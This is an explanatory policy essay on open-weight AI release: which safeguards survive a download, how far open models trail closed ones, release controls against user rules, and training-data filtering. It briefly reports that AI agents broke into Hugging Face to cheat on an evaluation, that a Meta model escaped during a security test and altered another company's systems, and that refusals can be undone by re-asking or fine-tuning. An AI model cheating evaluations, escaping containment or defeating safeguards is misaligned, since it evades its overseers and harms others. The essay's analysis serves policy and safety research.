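# Governing open-weight AI models at release: safeguards, release decisions and who can influence them

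## Open weights, safeguards and the chain from developer to user

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China publish their main models this way, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have each released some. After publication, the developer cannot see what people do with the model or take it back. Efforts to limit the model's potential harm can therefore focus on the developer and the model before release, or on the companies and people who run the model afterwards. Much of the argument over open weights is about how to divide effort between the two.

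A language model is a long calculation that converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to improve the output. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) puts the number of weights in the billions, and the largest models now have trillions. The file that stores the weights contains almost everything the developer paid for. Anyone who has it can run the model without an account, study its inner workings, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to add an ability or remove a safeguard. They can also publish the altered copy, known as a derivative model.

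Most of the strongest models are closed. A user of Anthropic's Claude sends text to computers under the company's control and gets text back, through an app or an API (a channel through which other software can use the model), but never receives the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can offer a hosted version too. Moonshot sells access to its models, but because it also publishes the weights, people can use the models without going through its service.

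People often call these models "open source", but in software that term implies that outsiders get everything they need to rebuild the program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, set a standard for AI in 2024 that requires developers to provide their training code and enough detail about their data for others to recreate it. Few large models qualify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that the label overstates how transparent most releases are. The missing information matters a good deal for science, because nobody can reproduce a model from its weights alone. It matters less for misuse, because someone who wants to repurpose a model needs the weights but not the original data.

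### From training data to user

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, illustrates who can do what. The chain begins with data. Moonshot's staff chose the text, images and video for training, and they could have left out material on, for example, making pathogens. Outsiders see little of this. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) lists the weights, a technical report and infrastructure technology as the contents of the release, but not the training data. The developer also has almost sole control over training, when it can teach the model to decline harmful requests and measure what the model can do.

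The developer then makes the release decision, which covers whether to publish the weights, in what version, when, to whom and on what terms. Governments, investors and outside testers may try to influence it. Moonshot first offered K3 as a hosted service and said it would publish the weights on 27 July.

The weights then go to a model hub, a site where people can download them. The largest is Hugging Face, which by July 2025 hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. A hub's operator can see what each account uploads and how often people download it, and can take pages down. The hub also hosts derivatives, including thousands whose makers advertise that they have removed the refusals. Once someone has downloaded a file, the operator gets no further information about that copy.

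Running K3 takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any one step. Stored at one byte each, the parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Many organisations will therefore rent K3 from a cloud host, a company that runs the weights on its own servers and sells access. The host can log prompts, filter answers and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. An organisation with enough hardware can run K3 itself, and then no outside company sees how it uses the model.

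A deployer builds the product, such as a coding assistant or a hospital's record search. The deployer writes the standing instructions, may fine-tune the model, and can usually read what users type. The user sees only the product and may never learn which model it runs on.

Upstream control means measures that act on the developer or the model, before or at release. Downstream control means measures that act on hosts, deployers and users after release. When a different company fills each role in the chain, downstream rules can apply at several points. But one well-equipped group can download the weights, run them on its own machines and be the only user. That group is then the host, deployer and user, and nobody else is in a position to notice what it does.

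### Which safeguards survive a download

A built-in safeguard is part of the model's weights, so every copy includes it. A service-level safeguard is software and staff work that a host puts around the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], July 2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) give largely the same account of what a developer loses by publishing the weights. The second paper is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, and the admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai is a leading publisher of open weights.

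| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Weights | Travels with the copy; often easy to undo |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | Weights | Travels with the copy; an adversary has to put the knowledge back |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Host's servers | Gone, unless the new host installs its own |
| Monitoring for misuse | Host's servers | The developer sees nothing; a cloud host can still watch its own customers |
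| Account bans | Host's servers | No account exists on private hardware |
| Watermarks added as the model generates text | Host's servers | Gone, unless the new host adds them |
| Repairs and withdrawal | Host's servers | Old copies go on working |

A case at Anthropic shows why the safeguards in the service-level rows matter. CBS News reports that the company found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Each step depended on the conversations passing through a service that Anthropic oversaw. If the same people had run an open-weight model on private servers, its developer would not have seen their conversations.

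The effort an attacker needs to defeat the safeguards built into an open-weight model (the model's tamper resistance) depends on how the developer made them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless", which is fair for protections on a server but too sweeping for built-in ones. Current practice does give him some support. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of the hacking exercises AISI set it, the testers simply asked again a few times.

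If Moonshot deleted K3's page, every existing copy would still run. People can copy the file without limit, and the copies have no link back to the company. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version, but users choose whether to install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Licences do not make up for this loss of control. Meta's terms forbade military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence that such terms have little force.

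A company that holds back a model's weights can still publish them a month later, but one that publishes too early cannot recall them. This asymmetry is the main reason to examine the release decision closely. It does not settle how cautious to be, since delay also has drawbacks, and some users want open weights precisely because nobody can withdraw them. A hospital or ministry that builds on a hosted model instead has to adapt when the provider changes or retires it.

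### What openness is good for

Open weights most clearly benefit research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs, needs access to the parameters, which an API does not give. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety work. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims against the model and test attacks with the same tools a real adversary would have.

Running a model on local machines helps protect privacy because no prompts go to its developer. A law firm or clinic can therefore use it on files that must stay on site, and it works without an internet connection. Users can also fine-tune a model for local needs. Tse and colleagues point to languages with little written material and to specialised trades that large companies may never find worth serving.

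Open-weight models compete with closed ones on price. On hacking tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 against $6.12 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and real costs vary with the host. Nobody has measured well whether such savings add up to much for whole economies. Özcan and colleagues concede that studies of open-weight AI are scarce and argue instead by analogy with open-source software, which one econometric study projects will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. The analogy may be too generous, because it compares software that runs on any laptop with a model that needs a rack of servers.

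The argument from defence was fairly abstract until July 2026, when intruders broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the pipeline that processes uploads. The attacker then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Autonomous AI agents carried out the whole attack, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team needed a model to read the log and reconstruct what had happened, and first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. Because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish the investigators from intruders and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

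The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. The analysis took hours, when the company would have expected it to take days, and the attack data and the stolen credentials in it stayed on those servers. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders in the middle of an attack cannot work with tools that refuse to look at malicious code or that flag their accounts.

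Delangue runs a business built on open models, and the incident is a single case. His company was more careful in its own write-up than some retellings were, and said the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. A provider could meet part of the complaint by giving verified investigators a less restricted service, though investigators would still be sending the stolen credentials to an outside company. OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken in, looking for secret information to cheat on an evaluation. Closed weights had not prevented the attack, but they did let OpenAI's security team detect the activity from its side, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done.

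A model's size limits its benefits as well as its dangers. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware and skill. By the same reasoning, a small company under attack may be unable to run GLM-5.2, even though it is free to download.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The decision to release an open model matters more when open models are close behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached an open model's score. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For instance,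 Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, now scores 153.5. The margins of error are too wide to draw firm conclusions from any single pair of models.

AISI looked only at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. The institute also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. It got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the networks have no defenders. It also warns against projecting the trend forward.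 Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in hacking ability, and the open models in the comparison had not matched them.

The newest estimate is a little larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again. Estimates can differ considerably even for a single model. AISI's short tasks put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind, while Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports a lag of about eight months on a broader measure used by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public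 benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts, which may serve open models in degraded form.

A lag of four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate from this evidence. Defenders have about that long to prepare before abilities that are now behind a closed company's filters may be available without them. But the lag is only a relative measure, and a model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

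Kimi K3 made these questions urgent. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 then ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding ranking. In Arena's broader text ranking, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at a 40% lower cost. It came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, The Wire China reported.

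Those rankings probably overstated how dangerous K3 was. Front-end coding means building web pages, and the first government tests, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. But a Chinese company was about to give away a model near the top of the general rankings, and within weeks American companies were arguing in public over whether the US government should restrict such releases. From 16 July until the planned release of the weights on 27 July, K3 was still a hosted service that Moonshot could monitor, repair or switch off. Then the company put the full weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them for free (Leung, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, 2026).

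## Controlling the release or regulating the user

Once Kimi K3's weights were on Hugging Face, only hosts, deployers, courts and police could limit its use, and only by people they could find. Hardly anyone in the debate over open weights wants to rely solely on controlling release or solely on regulating use. People disagree about which to rely on more, and about how dangerous a model must be to justify holding back its weights.

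### The case for acting before release

Few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier, but a successful open release reaches a very large number of machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The number of people is smaller, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. Even so, a regulator could inspect only a small fraction of these users, but it could quite easily send inspectors to OpenAI.

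Most of those users are also invisible. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes how staff of two US House committees tried in 2026 to find out how much American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models. Some of their data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. In August, 60% of the American traffic it handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The investigators warned that such figures could "drastically understate" the real use, because a company that runs a model on its own servers does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records. A group planning an attack would be much harder to count than these lawful businesses, three of which answered the investigators' questions.

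Rules for users also depend on the police being able to identify offenders and on offenders fearing punishment. A fraudster may work anonymously from a country that does not cooperate with the victim's. Someone planning a mass killing already accepts the risk of life in prison, so a further penalty for using AI adds little deterrence. Many countries punish people who use AI to make sexual images of children, yet Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tool for making them. These laws may have deterred many others, but they did not stop people from altering and sharing the models.

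A single skilled offender can supply many unskilled ones. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user does not need to know how to remove a safeguard if a professional team has already removed it and uploaded the altered model. In that case, a rule for users has to cover everyone who downloads it.

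An open-weight release is permanent, which is another reason to act early. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model.

### The case for rules on use

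The same model can help one person repair a security flaw and another exploit it. At release, the developer has to guess what mix of people will use the model, and withholding the weights keeps them from everyone. Rules on use can instead be enforced against individuals after they do something wrong.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, develops this argument in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). A model can write a command that deletes a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions the model was given by a product's builder, who also decides whether a person must approve the action first and whether anyone can undo it. Similarly, he argues that someone who uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud, not the Drupal project. The project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code, because it controls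 that process.

The user is not always the obvious wrongdoer, though it seems fair to hold wrongdoers responsible. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, gives the example of a person in distress who asks a model for help with self-harm. A rule that holds users responsible for what they generate makes little sense in that case. Punishment is also a poor way to deal with harms on the scale of a pandemic, since it comes after people have died.

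Lawful users have a lot to lose when a developer withholds a model. The House investigators found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the small chunk of text by which companies charge) as Chinese ones, though that is the widest gap between advertised prices, not a typical saving. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model, which it could hardly have done through an ordinary chat service. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". If Moonshot had kept its weights private, the burden of any resulting safety gain would have fallen on these companies, even though they were not threatening anyone.

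Withholding a model may also achieve little if another company soon publishes something similar. The closest thing to a real test, in June 2026, involved closed models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The next day, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run. The two American models stayed offline for 18 days, which helped Chinese developers, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

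This episode is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks, because Z.ai did not train GLM-5.2 in response to the order from Washington. The model was also months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it offered businesses a capable model that no government could switch off without giving criminals the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Restrictions can thus drive away lawful customers quickly while still denying attackers some abilities for at least a few months.

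### What user rules consist of

Criminal law is the only kind of user rule that does not depend on a host or on the offender's goodwill. If someone uses a model to steal money, the police can start from the victim, the bank transfer or a seized computer, and they may never need to know which model was used. However, they usually start after the harm. A legislature could let them act earlier by making it an offence to distribute or possess a particular model, but they would still have to find the copy.

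An acceptable-use policy lists what people must not do with a developer's model. Klyman found 127 categories of prohibited use across the policies of 30 developers. Policies for open models listed 24.5 categories on average, against 20 for closed ones. He suggests that one reason may be that an open developer has little reason to keep its list short when it cannot enforce it against individuals anyway. He still expects companies to comply because their lawyers worry about the consequences, and most other users don't want to make prohibited material, so the policy works best on the people who pose the least danger.

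Developers can give such a policy more force by writing it into the model's licence. But a licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, since a training process sets them rather than a human author. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, warn that restrictions on the use of AI may rest on "a house of cards". A developer might still sue for breach of contract, but would have to show that the user agreed to one. Tse and colleagues also note that people who upload derivative models do not reliably carry over the original terms, so a later user may never see them.

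Identity checks and account bans require someone who controls the user's access to the model. A cloud host can apply both to its customers. A hub can check people only once, before they download the model, and can't control what they do with the file or whom they give it to. Tse and colleagues conclude that after an open release, hubs and deployers have to take over these measures from the developer. Anthropic found in June that identity checks can be hard even for a company with full control of its service.

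So little besides criminal law restrains a determined offender who has enough hardware to run a model without a host. The number of such offenders depends on the model. Few people can run K3 privately, so cloud hosts' rules would apply to most of those who tried to misuse it. A small model that runs on a laptop needs no host, though it can usually do less damage.

### How often developers set rules at all

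In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked how many developers try to tell users what they may do. They examined the model card (the page describing the model and its limits), any acceptable-use policy and the licence for each of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. To see how much the cards covered safety, they searched them for keywords based on a risk taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

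Of the 500 models, 498 had a card, and 376 cards included something specific about safety. Explicit licences covered 425 models (85%), but only 106 (21.2%) came with a use policy. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, with download numbers explaining less than 1% of the variation in the keyword counts. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google writing a good deal about safety and Alibaba's Qwen team much less.

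The licences often undermined the policies. Of the models, 61.4% had permissive licences borrowed from open-source software, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use the model for any purpose. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but the model cards do not mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache licence. Someone who downloads one has broad permission to use it and may not know that Alibaba's policy forbids some uses.

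Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce such a policy. American judges are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them. A permissive licence may override the policy even if the user read it. If the policy were enforceable, the developer would still need to learn of a violation.

The researchers propose a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached, a standard safety card that records which other models influenced the training, and steps on the hub, such as making people acknowledge the safety information before they download a model. The hub could also remove models with a record of misuse. These measures seem sensible and easy to implement, and clearer terms would also help companies' lawyers. There is no evidence that the measures reduce harm, though, as the researchers acknowledge when they call for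 studies that compare misuse of well-documented and poorly documented models. Their survey counts documents, and a card can contain the word "biological" without giving a reader any useful information. The survey also ranks models by downloads, which gives no extra weight to the most capable models, where misuse would matter most.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that misuse of a new open-weight model would cause 10 units of harm a month for 24 months. Withholding the weights would prevent 80% of that harm until another company released an equivalent unrestricted model four months later, so it would avoid 0.8 × 10 × 4 = 32 units. Rules for users would prevent only 10% of the harm, but they would continue to apply after the replacement arrived, so they would avoid 0.1 × 10 × 24 = 24 units.

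A government can combine withholding with user rules. During the first four months, withholding leaves 2 units of harm a month and user rules prevent a tenth of that, so together they avoid 8.2 units a month, or 32.8 over the period. For the remaining 20 months, user rules avoid 1 unit a month. The total is 52.8, slightly less than the sum of what withholding (32) and user rules (24) would each avoid alone, because withholding already prevents some of the harm that user rules would have prevented.

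To find out when user rules do better than withholding, write *w* for the share of harm that withholding prevents, *L* for the lead in months before a replacement appears, and *T* for the whole period. User rules come out ahead if the share they prevent is greater than *w* × *L* / *T*. Here that is 0.8 × 4 / 24, or about 13%. A modest improvement in enforcement, from 10% to 14%, would therefore reverse the ranking. A longer lead makes it much harder for user rules to catch up:

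| | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by withholding alone | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Harm avoided by user rules alone (10%) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Harm avoided by both | 52.8 | 81.6 | 110.4 |
| Share user rules must prevent to beat withholding | 13.3% | 26.7% | 40% |

With a 12-month lead, user rules would have to prevent more than 40% of the harm, which looks unachievable if offenders can run the model privately. User rules regain the advantage over a longer period. If the harm lasted 48 months, a four-month lead would put the break-even point at under 7%.

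The lead depends on who is deciding. The lag of four to eight months between open and closed models is a rough guide to the lead of a frontier company deciding whether to publish its best model. A developer whose model only matches one already available has no lead, so withholding the model prevents nothing (this is the idea behind marginal risk). The lead also depends on other developers' choices, because if several of them hold back, the effect of each one's restraint lasts longer.

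The example so far omits the benefits that lawful users lose from withholding. Suppose they lose 3 units a month, measured on the same scale as the harm. Over four months they lose 12 units, which reduces the value of withholding from 32 to 20, below the 24 for user rules. The two options are equal when lawful users lose 2 units a month. With a 12-month lead, this break-even loss rises to 6 units a month, because withholding then prevents much more harm.

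If a government already has user rules, withholding can still be worth adding when lawful users lose more than 2 units a month from it. It prevents another 7.2 units of harm a month while the lead lasts, so it is worth adding as long as lawful users lose less than that. At a loss of 3 units a month, the combination is still worth 40.8. People debating whether to control releases or regulate users can easily miss this because they compare the policies as alternatives, when the practical choice may be whether to add one to what already exists.

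The lost benefit would be hard to estimate. A developer that withholds the weights can still sell a hosted version of the model, which would satisfy many customers. The loss falls on the researchers, companies and others who need the weights themselves. User rules also have drawbacks, such as the loss of privacy when a host monitors people, and the example counts these drawbacks as zero.

A monthly average also counts credit-card fraud and a pandemic as different amounts of the same kind of harm. If most of the expected harm comes from a small chance of a catastrophe, 10% is probably too high a figure for user rules, because the people who would try to cause one are the hardest to deter. A four-month delay helps only if defenders can use the time. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, but nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

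### The July 2026 letter and the replies to it

In July, reports that US officials might restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models prompted a public argument over open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies issued an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia and Palantir. The count reached 77 three days later, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed despite selling mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

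Microsoft and the other signatories admit that a developer loses control of its weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique that lawmakers should distinguish from theft.

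Many of the signatories would profit from more open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and several others rent out servers. That does not make them wrong, and the Hugging Face investigation is a good example of the defensive use they have in mind. Their comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer who finds a flaw in source code can see the faulty line and rewrite it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights this way. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but by the time someone has demonstrated harm from an open-weight model, its copies will have spread too widely to recall.

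Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He says that publishing model weights hardly affects this risk. His second fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, or will not behave as intended. He thinks open weights may add to this danger, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

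The same objection applies to a milder plan that the Trump administration later considered. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites three people who said that officials had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This rule for deployers might well achieve its purpose of reducing American dependence on Chinese technology, but it would not protect against misuse, because only harmless companies would comply.

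Amodei proposes three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. In the worked example, the restrictions on chips and distillation would lengthen the lead by slowing the companies most likely to publish a replacement. Testing would identify the models worth withholding. Amodei also disputes the signatories' claim that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he expects that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. He presents this as a concern for testing to settle, and the signatories offer no evidence on biology that would settle it in favour of defenders.

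Anthropic sells closed models, so Amodei also has a commercial interest. The best objection to his position is that compulsory testing can shut out smaller developers if only large companies can afford it. He partly answers this by supporting proposals that exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. He is less clear about what should happen when a model fails a test. The test achieves little if the developer may release the model anyway, but if the developer may not, then he does favour banning some open-weight models, though not the whole category.

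Buytaert, who firmly supports open weights, discusses in more detail how the duties might be divided. He would make developers responsible for testing and the release decision, hubs for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise directs policymakers towards the firms that provide access to models.

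Buytaert would allow a government to block a release only if it has clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move it to another country or website. By "catastrophic" he means mass casualties or something comparable. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but he expects that one eventually will.

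His approach relies mostly on people who can act on specific uses, which suits ordinary harms well. His test for exceptional harms is harder to apply, because a government will rarely have clear evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened. His second condition is also hard to apply when a rival is a few months behind. In the worked example, withholding the model for four months avoids 32 of 240 units, which one official might call meaningful and another might call a delay. Unless a government decides beforehand how much delay is enough, the test will tend to favour release.

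The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government favouritism towards closed models would currently pose a greater risk, to innovation and liberty, than open models do. It worries that if people can get AI only from a few companies, officials can press those companies to control what people may ask or learn. The June order to Anthropic gives that concern some support. Cato is less reliable on security. It attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Claude, although OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, and it does not address the fact that a release cannot be undone. A defender of upstream control could accept everything Cato writes about competition and still want tests for the few most capable models.

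Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that open models should go through the same government review as closed ones. The White House had just exempted open models from its voluntary testing plan (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). MacCarthy agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse a company from testing. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, version 1.2, which would need less scrutiny than version 1.1 under the exemption.

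Critics say such a review would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards it checks. MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. That is true, but the cases differ somewhat because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and refuse the job. A review that tested the model with its safeguards already removed would answer the critics better.

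They also object that a ban on a model that failed would be unenforceable. MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material despite knowing that some people will break the law. These are only analogies, and copyright infringement remains common despite being illegal. His stronger argument is that most people get weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or use them through a large cloud company, and American law can reach both. Khawam similarly thinks export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. This approach would make a model as large as K3 significantly harder for most people to use. It would be less effective against a small model, or against someone who downloads from a hub in another country.

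To address the foreign hubs, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, which he thinks is feasible on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He would also require every model, open or closed, domestic or foreign, to comply with safety rules to gain access to the American market. That would give Moonshot a reason to submit K3's successors for testing if it wants to keep its American customers. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in the United States would lose much less by refusing.

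## Building safeguards into the weights

Testing rules such as MacCarthy's would give developers a stronger reason to make their models hard to misuse, but after publishing a model, developers can rely only on protections in its weights. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, teach the finished model to refuse, try to erase dangerous knowledge it has learned, or train it to resist later tampering. Some of these methods withstand fine-tuning far longer than others. Filtering the data has held up best so far, but the good results come mostly from biology, and developers now need it to work for hacking too.

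### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text across trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues point out that knowledge is hard to remove after this stage. It therefore makes sense to keep the model from learning dangerous information during pre-training.

The developer first decides what counts as hazardous. "Biology" would be far too broad for most purposes, and "instructions for making a weapon" too narrow, because someone could assemble the instructions from research papers that never mention weapons. The developer then searches the training data for matching documents, removes them and trains the model on the rest. After training, the developer tests whether the model lacks the hazardous knowledge and whether its other abilities have suffered. Finally, the developer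 simulates an attack by training the model on hazardous text and measuring how quickly it acquires the knowledge. The developer needs this last test to determine whether the model never learned the material or learned it but doesn't show it.

Hazardous documents are hard to find because they are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a collection of a billion documents contains 100,000 hazardous ones, and a quick keyword search catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The search would flag 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. Deleting everything it flags would remove more than 100 harmless documents for each hazardous one.

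A second, more careful filter can reduce the number of harmless documents deleted. Suppose a small language model checks the flagged documents, clears 90% of the harmless ones and wrongly clears 5% of the hazardous ones. The developer then deletes about 90,000 hazardous documents and a million harmless ones, or 0.1% of the collection. The second filter needs little compute because it processes only about 1% of the data. But nearly 10,000 hazardous documents remain, and nobody knows how many a model needs to see to learn the hazardous material. Casper and colleagues note that larger models, and those that learn more from each example, may need stricter filtering.

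### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying how they filtered the data. They aimed to filter out knowledge related to biological threats, and measured that knowledge with proxy questions about the underlying science to avoid testing anyone's ability to build a weapon. The filter used a keyword list to pick out suspicious documents and a trained classifier to judge them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

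The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the unfiltered ones, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, according to Casper and colleagues, so filtered models might still be worse at some related areas of biology that general tests hardly cover.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times that of the best existing safeguards added after pre-training. A filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning, whereas fine-tuning can quickly uncover knowledge that a model has learned to hide.

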